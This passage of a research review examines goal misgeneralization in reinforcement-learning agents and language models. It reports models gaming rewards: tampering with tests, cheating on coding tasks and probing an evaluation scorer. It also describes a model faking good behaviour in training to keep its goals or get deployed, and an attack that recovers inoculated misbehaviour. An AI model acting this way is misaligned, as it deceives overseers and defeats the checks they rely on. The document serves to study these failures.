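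The researchers ran the agent once in each of 10,000 mazes. They kept the 5,239 mazes in which the cheese was outside the training region and the route to it split off from the route to the corner at a point they call the decision square. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, so always predicting "cheese" would have been right that often. A regression on three distances was right 82.4% of the time. The agent was less likely to reach the cheese when the cheese was far from the corner or far from the decision square, measured either in steps or in a straight line.

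The effect of straight-line distance is surprising because a mouse cannot walk through walls, so an ideal agent would care only about the number of steps. Mini and colleagues infer that cheese attracts the agent partly by being visually close. The evidence for this is weak. The two distances from the decision square are closely related, and dropping the straight-line distance lowered the accuracy only to 81.7%. In 13 networks trained with different region sizes, the agent was always less likely to go to the cheese when either of the other two distances was larger, but the straight-line distance had no effect in three networks and the opposite effect in one.

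The regression still got more than one maze in six wrong. Dorn, Alex and Krueger (2023), in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, had similar trouble in a simple environment where they could specify some goals to the agent explicitly, a method called goal conditioning, but not others. Their agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, and the choice between them was "often inexplicable". They suggest that subtle features of the environment act as an unstated instruction to pursue one goal or another.

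The distances in the cheese mazes are an example of such features. However, some choices may have no such explanation, because these agents sample their actions from a probability distribution. Running the maze agent many times in each maze would help distinguish the two possibilities. If it goes to the cheese in half of its runs through the same maze, no feature of the maze can predict its choice in a given run.

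### Inside the maze network

A convolutional network turns an image into grids of numbers called channels. About halfway through, the maze network has 128 channels, each 16 by 16. Mini and colleagues found 11 in which high values marked the position of the cheese.

To test these channels, they replaced the channels' values with values from a different maze. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, the replacement should change nothing when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. Across 200 mazes, the replacement changed the most probable action at the decision square in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place and in 40% when the cheese was somewhere else. So the channels mostly affect this choice through the cheese's position, but they carry other information too.

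A second measure, the average change in action probabilities across all open squares of 30 mazes, shows a weaker contrast. The change was 0.88% for cheese in the same place and 1.26% for cheese in a random place. For 11 randomly chosen channels, the changes were 0.60% and 0.54%.

The researchers could also redirect the mouse by raising a single number in one channel, which often sent it towards the corresponding part of the maze. They scored each target square by the geometric mean of the action probabilities along the shortest path to it. In 13-by-13 mazes without cheese, the average score was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. These are per-step averages, so on a ten-step path they would correspond to a 1.3% and a 2.6% chance of walking to the square without a wrong move. Putting real cheese on the square worked better than either edit, so the network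 probably has other ways of tracking cheese.

The last set of edits is most relevant to how many goals the agent has. The researchers recorded the network's activity in a maze with and without the cheese, then subtracted the difference, the "cheese vector", from its activity while the agent was choosing actions. Across 100 mazes, this made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese. Adding a similar vector for the corner made it more likely to go there, and applying both edits together produced both effects. But adding the cheese vector did not make the agent more likely to go for the cheese, and subtracting the corner vector did not make it less likely to go to the corner.

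One objection is that the cheese channels may record where the cheese is rather than how strongly the agent pursues it. Subtracting the cheese vector usually had the same effect as hiding the cheese, which fits this reading well. So does the finding that a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first maze, since a general loss of interest in cheese would not depend on the cheese's position.

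The same distinction matters for a Minecraft agent. *Interpretability in Action* (Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues, 2024) describes how the agent punched a villager to death after mistaking him for a tree trunk, because he wore brown and was standing still under green leaves. Jucys and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, but the agent may have had the right goal, getting wood, and misidentified the villager.

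Another analysis of the maze network, *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, examines layers closer to the output, where channels correspond to directions. When the total activity of channel 73 was high at a decision square, the mouse went right 98% of the time, whether or not the cheese was in the training region. In these cases, moving right always led towards the cheese if it was in that region, but if it was elsewhere, the mouse's move right led towards the cheese in 33% of mazes and towards the corner in 65%.

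Channel 121 does the same for "up". Setting it to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom right corner raised the mouse's success rate from 40% to 52%. This result confirms that the channel causes upward movement, but it is weaker evidence for a separate corner-seeking goal, because the mouse starts at the bottom left and almost any edit that discouraged it from going up might have helped. The post's hypothesis is that many components each push for an action, the final layers add up the pushes, and the mouse moves in the direction with the largest total.

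Recent work on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban suggests ways to test this. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses linear classifiers, called probes, to read an agent's plans from its network's internal activity. For each square, the probes predict how the agent will later step onto it and which way it will push a box off it. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes how a Sokoban network plans. Similar probes in the maze network might reveal whether it represents a route to the cheese even when the mouse is heading for the corner. If it represented both routes at once, the case for competing tendencies would be much stronger.

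It would also help to know in advance what the probes should find. In the game used by *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), an agent moves objects into buckets and has to infer a hidden rule from whether the game accepts each move. The experimenters know which concepts the rule depends on and which features of the board it ignores, so they can check whether the network separates the two. Nobody had this information for the maze network, where the researchers picked out the 11 channels by eye.

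### Whether CoinRun networks detect the coin

A CoinRun agent can tend to pursue coins only if its network detects them, and at least one network did. Researchers who analysed it in 2020 found a feature in the third of its five convolutional layers that responded strongly to coins, and coins generally raised the network's estimate of success. At one point, a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, apparently registered as a coin, and the estimate rose from 95% to 98% for a single step.

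An agent can detect the coin without pursuing it. For two kinds of hazard, the researchers showed that the features they had found affected the agent's play. When they edited the network to ignore buzzsaws, for example, the share of levels it failed because of buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%. They did not run this kind of test for coins, and they would have learned little from it in ordinary levels, because an agent that ignores the coin still runs into it at the wall. They also noted that coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level, so a network could divide the credit between them in many ways and make the same predictions.

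Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, reached the opposite conclusion about another CoinRun agent. They let the agent hand control to an expert whenever its action probabilities showed that it was uncertain. When the coin was placed at random, the agent handed over control mostly at the right-hand wall and rarely when it came across the coin.

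Trinh and colleagues then trained two controllers on the test levels to decide when the expert should take over. One received the game image and called the expert 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it was not. The other received only the activity of the agent's second-to-last layer and called the expert 6.1% of the time when the coin was visible and 13.4% when it was not. It did so mainly near ledges, where many of the coins were. The researchers suggest that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all.

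Their evidence does not support a claim that strong. The second controller may have had some information about the coin but relied on ledges because they were a good enough guide. The second-to-last layer is also where one would least expect to find information about the coin, because by then a network may have discarded whatever it does not need for choosing an action. The two results could both be right if a network detects the coin in its middle layers and loses that information before the output. The results also come from different networks, and the 2020 one trained for about 2 billion steps, ten times as long as Langosco and colleagues' agents. Training a probe for the coin at every layer of one misgeneralizing agent would settle the question for that agent.

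### Selected goals or reinforced tendencies

Researchers also disagree about how training produces a mixture of goals. On one view, training selects the policies that earn the most reward, and inductive bias breaks ties. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, which summarises a discussion of CoinRun, asks whether an implicit Occam's razor picks the simplest goal compatible with the training reward.

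Proponents of shard theory argue that reward updates strengthen whatever computations led to the rewarded actions. They conclude that an agent builds up several tendencies, which different situations activate, and that none of them has to maximise reward by itself.

The behaviour of the agent trained on the five-by-five region seems to support shard theory. In a full-sized maze, at least nine squares in that region are open, so the cheese is in the corner square in at most one training maze in nine. Going to the corner and staying there would therefore often earn nothing. If training kept only reward-maximising goals, and the candidates were "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner", the agent should always go to the cheese. Shard theory predicts the agent's mixture of the two behaviours, because moving towards the corner and towards nearby cheese both regularly preceded reward.

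Defenders of selection can reply that hardly anyone holds the strict version, in which reward always comes first. Under that version, a network that had memorised every training level would do as well as any other, which nobody expects. Inductive bias can also outweigh small differences in reward, as it does for Elliott and colleagues' idealised learner.

A second, stronger reply to the argument from the mazes is that selection can also explain the behaviour if a goal can contain a condition. The policy "head for the corner until there is cheese nearby, then go to the cheese" would find the cheese in every training maze with little or no delay. In the test mazes it would go for cheese close to its route and miss cheese far away, which roughly matches the regression results. Whether this policy has one goal or two depends partly on how it is described. Shah and colleagues accept something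 similar in their definition, under which an agent has "no unique revealed objective".

The behavior of the agents trained with the smallest regions is hard to explain with shard theory. When the cheese was always in the corner square or within the two-by-two region around it during training, the agents did not pursue cheese outside the top-right five-by-five region, even though approaching the cheese had preceded every reward they received. Gradient starvation could explain this if the agents first learned to go to the corner. But then shard theory also needs an inductive bias to determine which of the computations that preceded reward become strong.

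Longer training might separate the two views. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* includes a guess that the mouse first learned to go to the corner, then began to learn about the cheese, and that training ended before the old goal had gone. Elliott and colleagues saw the same order in their simpler maze. If the pull of the corner fades with further training in the same mazes, selection for reward is still weakening it. If the pull persists after the agent has stopped making mistakes, training has left a tendency that selection for reward no longer removes.

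### How a mixture changes causal claims

If an agent has several tendencies, a cause such as salience may shift the balance between them without replacing one goal with another. The size of its effect then depends on the test levels. Suppose the probability that a mouse goes to the cheese is

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b-0.2d)}}$$

where d is the number of steps to the cheese and b is the strength of the pull towards it. Suppose also that some change in training raises b from 2 to 3. The numbers are invented, but the pattern would be similar for any curve of this shape.

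| Steps to the cheese | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 73% | 88% |
| 15 | 27% | 50% |
| 30 | 2% | 5% |

A researcher who tested only the farthest cheese would conclude that the change hardly matters, while one who tested only cheese 15 steps away would see a large effect. The second researcher might also report that half of the agents had learned the right goal, even though every agent went to the cheese half of the time.

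An average over agents and levels cannot show whether each agent has one wrong goal or several. The CoinRun sweep counted how often agents missed a moved coin, so the improvement at 2% could mean that the agents switched to pursuing the coin or that they pursued it in more situations. Ramanauskas and Şimşek avoided this problem by measuring each agent's preference separately. A mixture of goals can also look consistent, since the preferences of Brown and Young's agents mostly fitted a single scale. An experimenter would have to report each agent's choices separately and break them down by the features that affect them, such as the distance to the cheese, to find out what a cause changed.

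## Whether the same causes act in language-model agents

Most of the maze agents began reinforcement learning untrained, but a language model first learns to predict an enormous amount of text. This pretraining gives it concepts such as honesty and cheating, and examples of how people expect an AI to behave. Reinforcement learning may then strengthen tendencies the model already has.

Researchers have tested only some of the candidate causes in language models trained by reinforcement learning. The most direct evidence concerns spurious correlations and cue salience, and some evidence concerns how training selects among earlier behaviours. Nobody seems to have tested whether these models favour proxies they encounter more often, or whether the models' own habits create misleading correlations. The split between actor and critic cannot explain failures that arise under GRPO, a common algorithm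 for language models that compares several attempts at the same prompt and trains no critic.

### A correct reward and an irrelevant cue

*Spurious Tool Use* trained agents with GRPO on 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics problems. The agents could search the web or run Python code, and they earned reward only for a correct final answer. In each training run, the researchers added one irrelevant cue to all the factual questions, such as a label that looked like an entry in a web index. They then added the same cue to mathematics problems, where a search is little use, and measured how often the agent searched.

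| Cue | Harder problems, without and with cue | Easier problems, without and with cue |
|---|---|---|
| Web-index label | 2.7%, 22.6% | 0.9%, 40.1% |
| Instruction to mark the final answer | 1.7%, 23.4% | 0.0%, 9.5% |
| "Reference" tag | 1.8%, 9.5% | 1.2%, 21.3% |

Adding a cue at test time raised the search rate by at most 1.8 percentage points in agents trained without cues. The correlation in training therefore caused most of the increase in agents trained with it.

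When cues suggesting Python were added to the mathematics problems, the agents learned no comparable shortcut. The researchers think this is because the agents never got better at mathematics. During training, accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while accuracy on mathematics stayed between 45% and 50%. An agent that has not learned to use a tool successfully gets little reward for using it, so there is little to link the tool to a cue. But the comparison covers only two tasks, which also differ in other ways. Before training, the model could already solve over half of the harder mathematics problems but only about a quarter of the factual questions, so it had more to gain from learning to search.

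Learning to use a tool successfully was also not enough to make a cue trigger needless use of it. Adding the Python-like cues to the factual questions raised needless searches by at most 3.5 points. The agents had learned to search, but the meaning of the cues did not fit searching.

An agent that searches when it sees a label may still be trying to answer the question, so these results are better evidence of a spurious habit than of a wrong goal. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a closer counterpart to CoinRun. The correct answer to every multiple-choice question in training is option A, so a model can earn the full reward by choosing A without considering the question. The trained model pursues option A's position instead of the correct answer, and its written reasoning no longer matches the option it selects.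 The title uses the term "reward hacking" for this behavior, although the reward was correct for every training question.

### The problem of attribution

That disagreement over names reflects the difficulty of identifying what causes an agent's behaviour. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents involved in a July incident seemed mainly to be trying to understand how their evaluation's scorer worked. Such behaviour could have at least three causes.

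A flawed reward function might have rewarded agents for fooling earlier scorers. Or every reward might have been correct, but knowing how a task is scored helped the agents complete it, much as keys helped the maze agent open chests. The agents could then keep looking for the scoring rules even after doing so stopped helping. Pretraining could also be responsible, because people write a great deal about gaming tests and about AI systems that do it.

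Outsiders seldom know what a commercial model's training reward favoured, and even complete records might not settle the question. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* points out that a model could learn a goal tied to the feedback mechanism itself, such as maximising the number its supervisor records. Tampering with that number can earn a high score under any reward function, so this goal could arise even if the designers specified the reward correctly.

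*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contains a general result on the second origin, that underspecified training may produce goal misgeneralization. Suppose a model learns to judge whether code is correct, and its evaluator never makes a mistake in training. "Report whether the code is correct" and "report what the evaluator will conclude" then earn the same reward. They differ only when the code is too difficult for the evaluator. Like the theorem about rare distinguishing levels, this result shows that misgeneralization is possible without showing how likely it is.

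Experiments can separate the three origins by changing one while holding the others fixed. Researchers have varied prompt wording and pretraining text in this way.

### Changing the prompt but not the reward

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, studied models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks in Anthropic's production training. The flawed reward reinforced cheating, so the cheating itself is not goal misgeneralization. But the models also misbehaved in situations where nothing had rewarded them for it, and that result is about generalization.

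The researchers then used a technique called inoculation prompting. They added a sentence to the training prompts saying that this kind of cheating was acceptable, and left it out of the tests. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that this reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75 to 90%. The reward was as flawed as before, so it cannot alone have determined how the cheating generalized.

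MacDiarmid and colleagues propose that models learn in pretraining to associate cheating with being a bad assistant, and that permission to cheat breaks this association. If so, models can learn different things from the same reward depending on what the rewarded action means to them. This could presumably happen with a correct reward too, but the experiment did not include one.

Another explanation is that the model ties its behaviour to whatever fixed text accompanies it in training. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) cites evidence for both accounts. Riché and Warncke attributed part of the effect to any fixed training prompt, while Tan and colleagues found that meaningless prompts did not work very well. Both mechanisms therefore probably contribute.

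An experiment in *Countdown-Code* (2026) shows how closely behaviour can depend on the prompt. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train two small Qwen models on arithmetic puzzles, which the models could solve properly or pass by tampering with the test. With an extra sentence in the training prompt, the models tampered almost every time. The tampering almost disappeared when the researchers removed the sentence at test time. Adding such a sentence, a technique called inoculation, deliberately uses a spurious correlation between the bad behaviour and a cue that will be absent later.

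Africa and Holmes cite a study by Wong and colleagues in which inoculation only partially prevented reward hacking in reinforcement learning. They also report that Anthropic has used the method in high-risk training settings for Claude Opus 4.6.

Later safety training can leave a similar gap. When MacDiarmid and colleagues further trained their cheating models on human preferences using chat-like prompts, the misbehaviour disappeared in chat-like tests. But up to 70% of it remained in some tests that required the models to carry out tasks. The models seem to have learned to behave well in chats, which this training did not distinguish from behaving well in general.

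### Narrow training with broad effects

The other evidence on this kind of spread comes mostly from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers and receives no reward. *Training Large Language Models on Narrow Tasks Can Lead to Broad Misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes models that had learned to write insecure code without telling the user. These models also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

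As a control in earlier experiments, the same group trained models to imitate the same insecure code, but had the user ask for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. These models seemed to behave normally. Since the answers were the same, the difference must have come from the requests, as it did with MacDiarmid and colleagues' prompts.

Dubiński and colleagues found that this good behaviour partly depended on how the test questions looked. GPT-4.1 models trained on the legitimate requests gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 7.1% of their answers were misaligned when the questions resembled the training requests. GPT-4o models showed little of this effect.

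The gap was larger when the researchers mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even with 90% insecure code in the mixture, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to fewer than 2.1% of ordinary questions. When asked to format its answer as a Python string, it gave misaligned answers 43.3% of the time, and still did so 31.2% of the time with only 20% insecure code.

Adding helpful conversations was a much weaker remedy than moving the coin in a few CoinRun levels, probably because the conversations did not look like code. They trained the model to behave well in chats, but not when a prompt resembled the insecure code examples. In CoinRun, the added levels directly penalised running past the coin.

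Dubiński and colleagues also tested inoculation on a model trained to imitate 90 answers matching Hitler's biography, along with 3,000 ordinary answers. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question had the same formatting as those 90 examples. After training with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", seven of ten models did so at most 1% of the time when the prompt was absent. With the prompt, the rate was close to 100%. In some models, "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also triggered the behavior, so they were reacting partly to the prompt's wording rather than its meaning.

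Two further experiments may help explain why inoculation worked better in production training, where models learn from their own attempts and write out their reasoning. In one, GPT-4.1 trained on deliberately wrong trivia answers under an inoculation prompt. Repeating the prompt at test time led to misaligned answers 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. In the other, the corresponding rate for DeepSeek-V3.1 was 18.4% in the original setting and 3.1% when the training examples included reasoning. Removing the reasoning from those same examples raised the rate only to 6.3%, so the reasoning itself accounts for only a small part of the improvement. Both experiments used supervised fine-tuning, without a reward, to imitate features of reinforcement learning.

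Africa and Holmes, who also used supervised fine-tuning, replaced the English inoculation prompt with an invented token that they deleted before deployment. When a Qwen model had learned reckless sports advice under an English prompt, typing that prompt produced misaligned answers 32% of the time. With the invented token, the rate was 0.1%. The behaviour had not gone, though, since an attacker with access to a Gemma model's weights could find prompts that restored nearly as much of it as in models inoculated in English. The method worked on reward hacking but not on sycophancy or harassment.

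### Changing what the model reads first

These experiments all start from a finished pretrained model, so they cannot show directly what pretraining contributed. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch and varied the text about AI in their training data. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

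The researchers then described high-stakes situations to each model, such as designing its own successor, and asked it to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices before any further training.

| Pretraining text | Situations like those in the added documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
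| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

With two options, a model that chose at random would choose the misaligned one 50% of the time. The first and third models are close to that rate, so their results are weak evidence that ordinary text gives a model bad goals. The fourth model's strong preference for aligned actions is more convincing, especially because it extended to situations that the added documents did not cover.

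That preference persisted through further training. All four models went through the same supervised fine-tuning and then learned from pairs of better and worse answers. When prompted to be a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Early goals persisted similarly in the maze agents of *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*.

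However, the model trained on text about badly behaved AI ended up better behaved than the one trained on ordinary text. The effects of early training therefore do not simply carry over. Tice and colleagues can only suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour makes it easier to train away. They trained one model per condition, so some differences may be due to chance. Training on text about well-behaved AI also did not prevent emergent misalignment when they tested for it.

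Tice and colleagues' experiment is good evidence that pretraining can affect a model's choices. But they did not use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, such as rewards for correct answers to mathematics problems, so the experiment does not show how those effects would interact with a correct but ambiguous reward.

### Selecting among existing behaviours

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) studied a correct reward in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, but they installed the competing behaviours themselves. They used supervised fine-tuning to teach a small model two roles. "Alice" answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, while "Bob" does the reverse. The model adopted each role about half the time.

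The model was then trained by reinforcement learning on questions with the label A, with reward only for correct answers. It took on the role of Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on questions with the label A rose from 40% to 63%, but on the same questions with the label B it fell from 40% to zero. The reward never favoured refusing, but it selected a role that included refusing questions with the label B.

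Barzdukas and colleagues also give a simple theory of this selection. Suppose the model is a mixture of fixed behaviours $\pi_i$, each with a weight $w_i$:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\sum_i w_i\,\pi_i(y\mid x),\qquad w_i=\frac{e^{\eta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\eta_j}}$$

If behaviour i earns an average reward $r_i$ and the whole mixture earns $\bar r$, training changes $\eta_i$ at the rate

$$\dot\eta_i=w_i\,(r_i-\bar r)$$

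Behaviours that earn less than the maximum reward eventually disappear. Among those that earn the maximum, behaviours that start with more weight grow faster, because the model tries them more often and training reinforces them each time.

For example, suppose a model pursues the intended goal in 30% of its attempts, pursues a proxy in 20%, and does something useless in the other 50%. The intended goal and the proxy each earn a reward of 1, and the useless behaviour earns 0. By the time training has reduced the useless behaviour to 1%, the model pursues the intended goal in about 82% of attempts and the proxy in about 17%. If the proxy had started at 30% and the intended goal at 20%, the final figures would be swapped. Training can therefore magnify a small advantage from pretraining even when both goals earn the same reward.

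A second experiment fits this prediction. The researchers fine-tuned a model to play three roles, which answered questions labelled with years up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refused later ones. The 2025 and 2026 roles would both earn full reward on questions labelled 2025, but the fine-tuning examples included the 2025 role three times as often. After reinforcement learning on questions labelled 2025, the model adopted the 2025 role 81% of the time. After further training on questions labelled 2026, it adopted the 2026 role 96% of the time. Accuracy on questions labelled 2027 stayed at zero, since none of the roles answered them.

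A real network doesn't store separate behaviours with one adjustable weight each, and Barzdukas and colleagues describe their constructions as deliberately artificial. The pattern still recurred in several other models, including one with 27 billion parameters. The experiments show what reinforcement learning does with competing behaviours once they exist, but they don't measure how often pretraining produces them.

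### The argument about scale

Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann argue in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* that much more capable models could still learn wrong goals. They assume that, other things being equal, training favours goals that correlate more consistently with reward. Training on a wider range of tasks would break many accidental correlations, like the one between the coin and the wall, but some would hold across almost every task. Acquiring resources is useful for so many purposes that training might reinforce it as a goal in its own right. Supervisors who share a false belief might likewise reward a model for being convincing instead of truthful.

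A more speculative mechanism may also act in language-model agents. A model that understood its own training could behave well to keep its goals from changing or to get its developers to deploy it. Almost any long-term goal would then produce high reward in training, so rewarding good behaviour would not remove the wrong goal.

Ngo and his co-authors argue that even if a highly capable model understands what its developers want, it may have a different goal. The training algorithm, rather than the model, selects the model's goals for low loss and for properties such as simplicity, and nothing guarantees that the developers' goal best meets those criteria.

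The objection has a stronger form that doesn't require the model to choose anything. A maze agent has to learn from pixels what cheese is, while a pretrained model already has concepts such as honesty and following instructions. Learning to act on an existing concept may take only a small change to the network, so the training algorithm might find the intended goal after relatively little reward. Ngo and his co-authors mention that InstructGPT, which learned to follow instructions from training in English, also followed them in French. This fits the objection, since the model had apparently learned something more general than obeying English sentences.

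This seems a good reason to expect fewer failures as crude as running past the coin. It is a weaker reason to expect fewer failures involving proxies that pretraining also supplies, such as saying what an evaluator wants to hear. If that goal earns as much reward as the intended one and starts with a larger weight, Barzdukas and colleagues' theory predicts that training will favor it. The misleading cues in *Spurious Tool Use* also suggest that existing concepts can help an agent learn the wrong feature as well as the right one.

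None of these experiments compares models of different sizes under a correct reward that two natural goals satisfy equally well. One could take the four models released by Tice and colleagues and train each on questions where a truthful answer and a pleasing answer usually earn the same reward. The share of questions that reward only the truthful answer would correspond to the share of levels with a moved coin. If the stronger objection is right, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI should need fewer of those questions to learn to answer truthfully.
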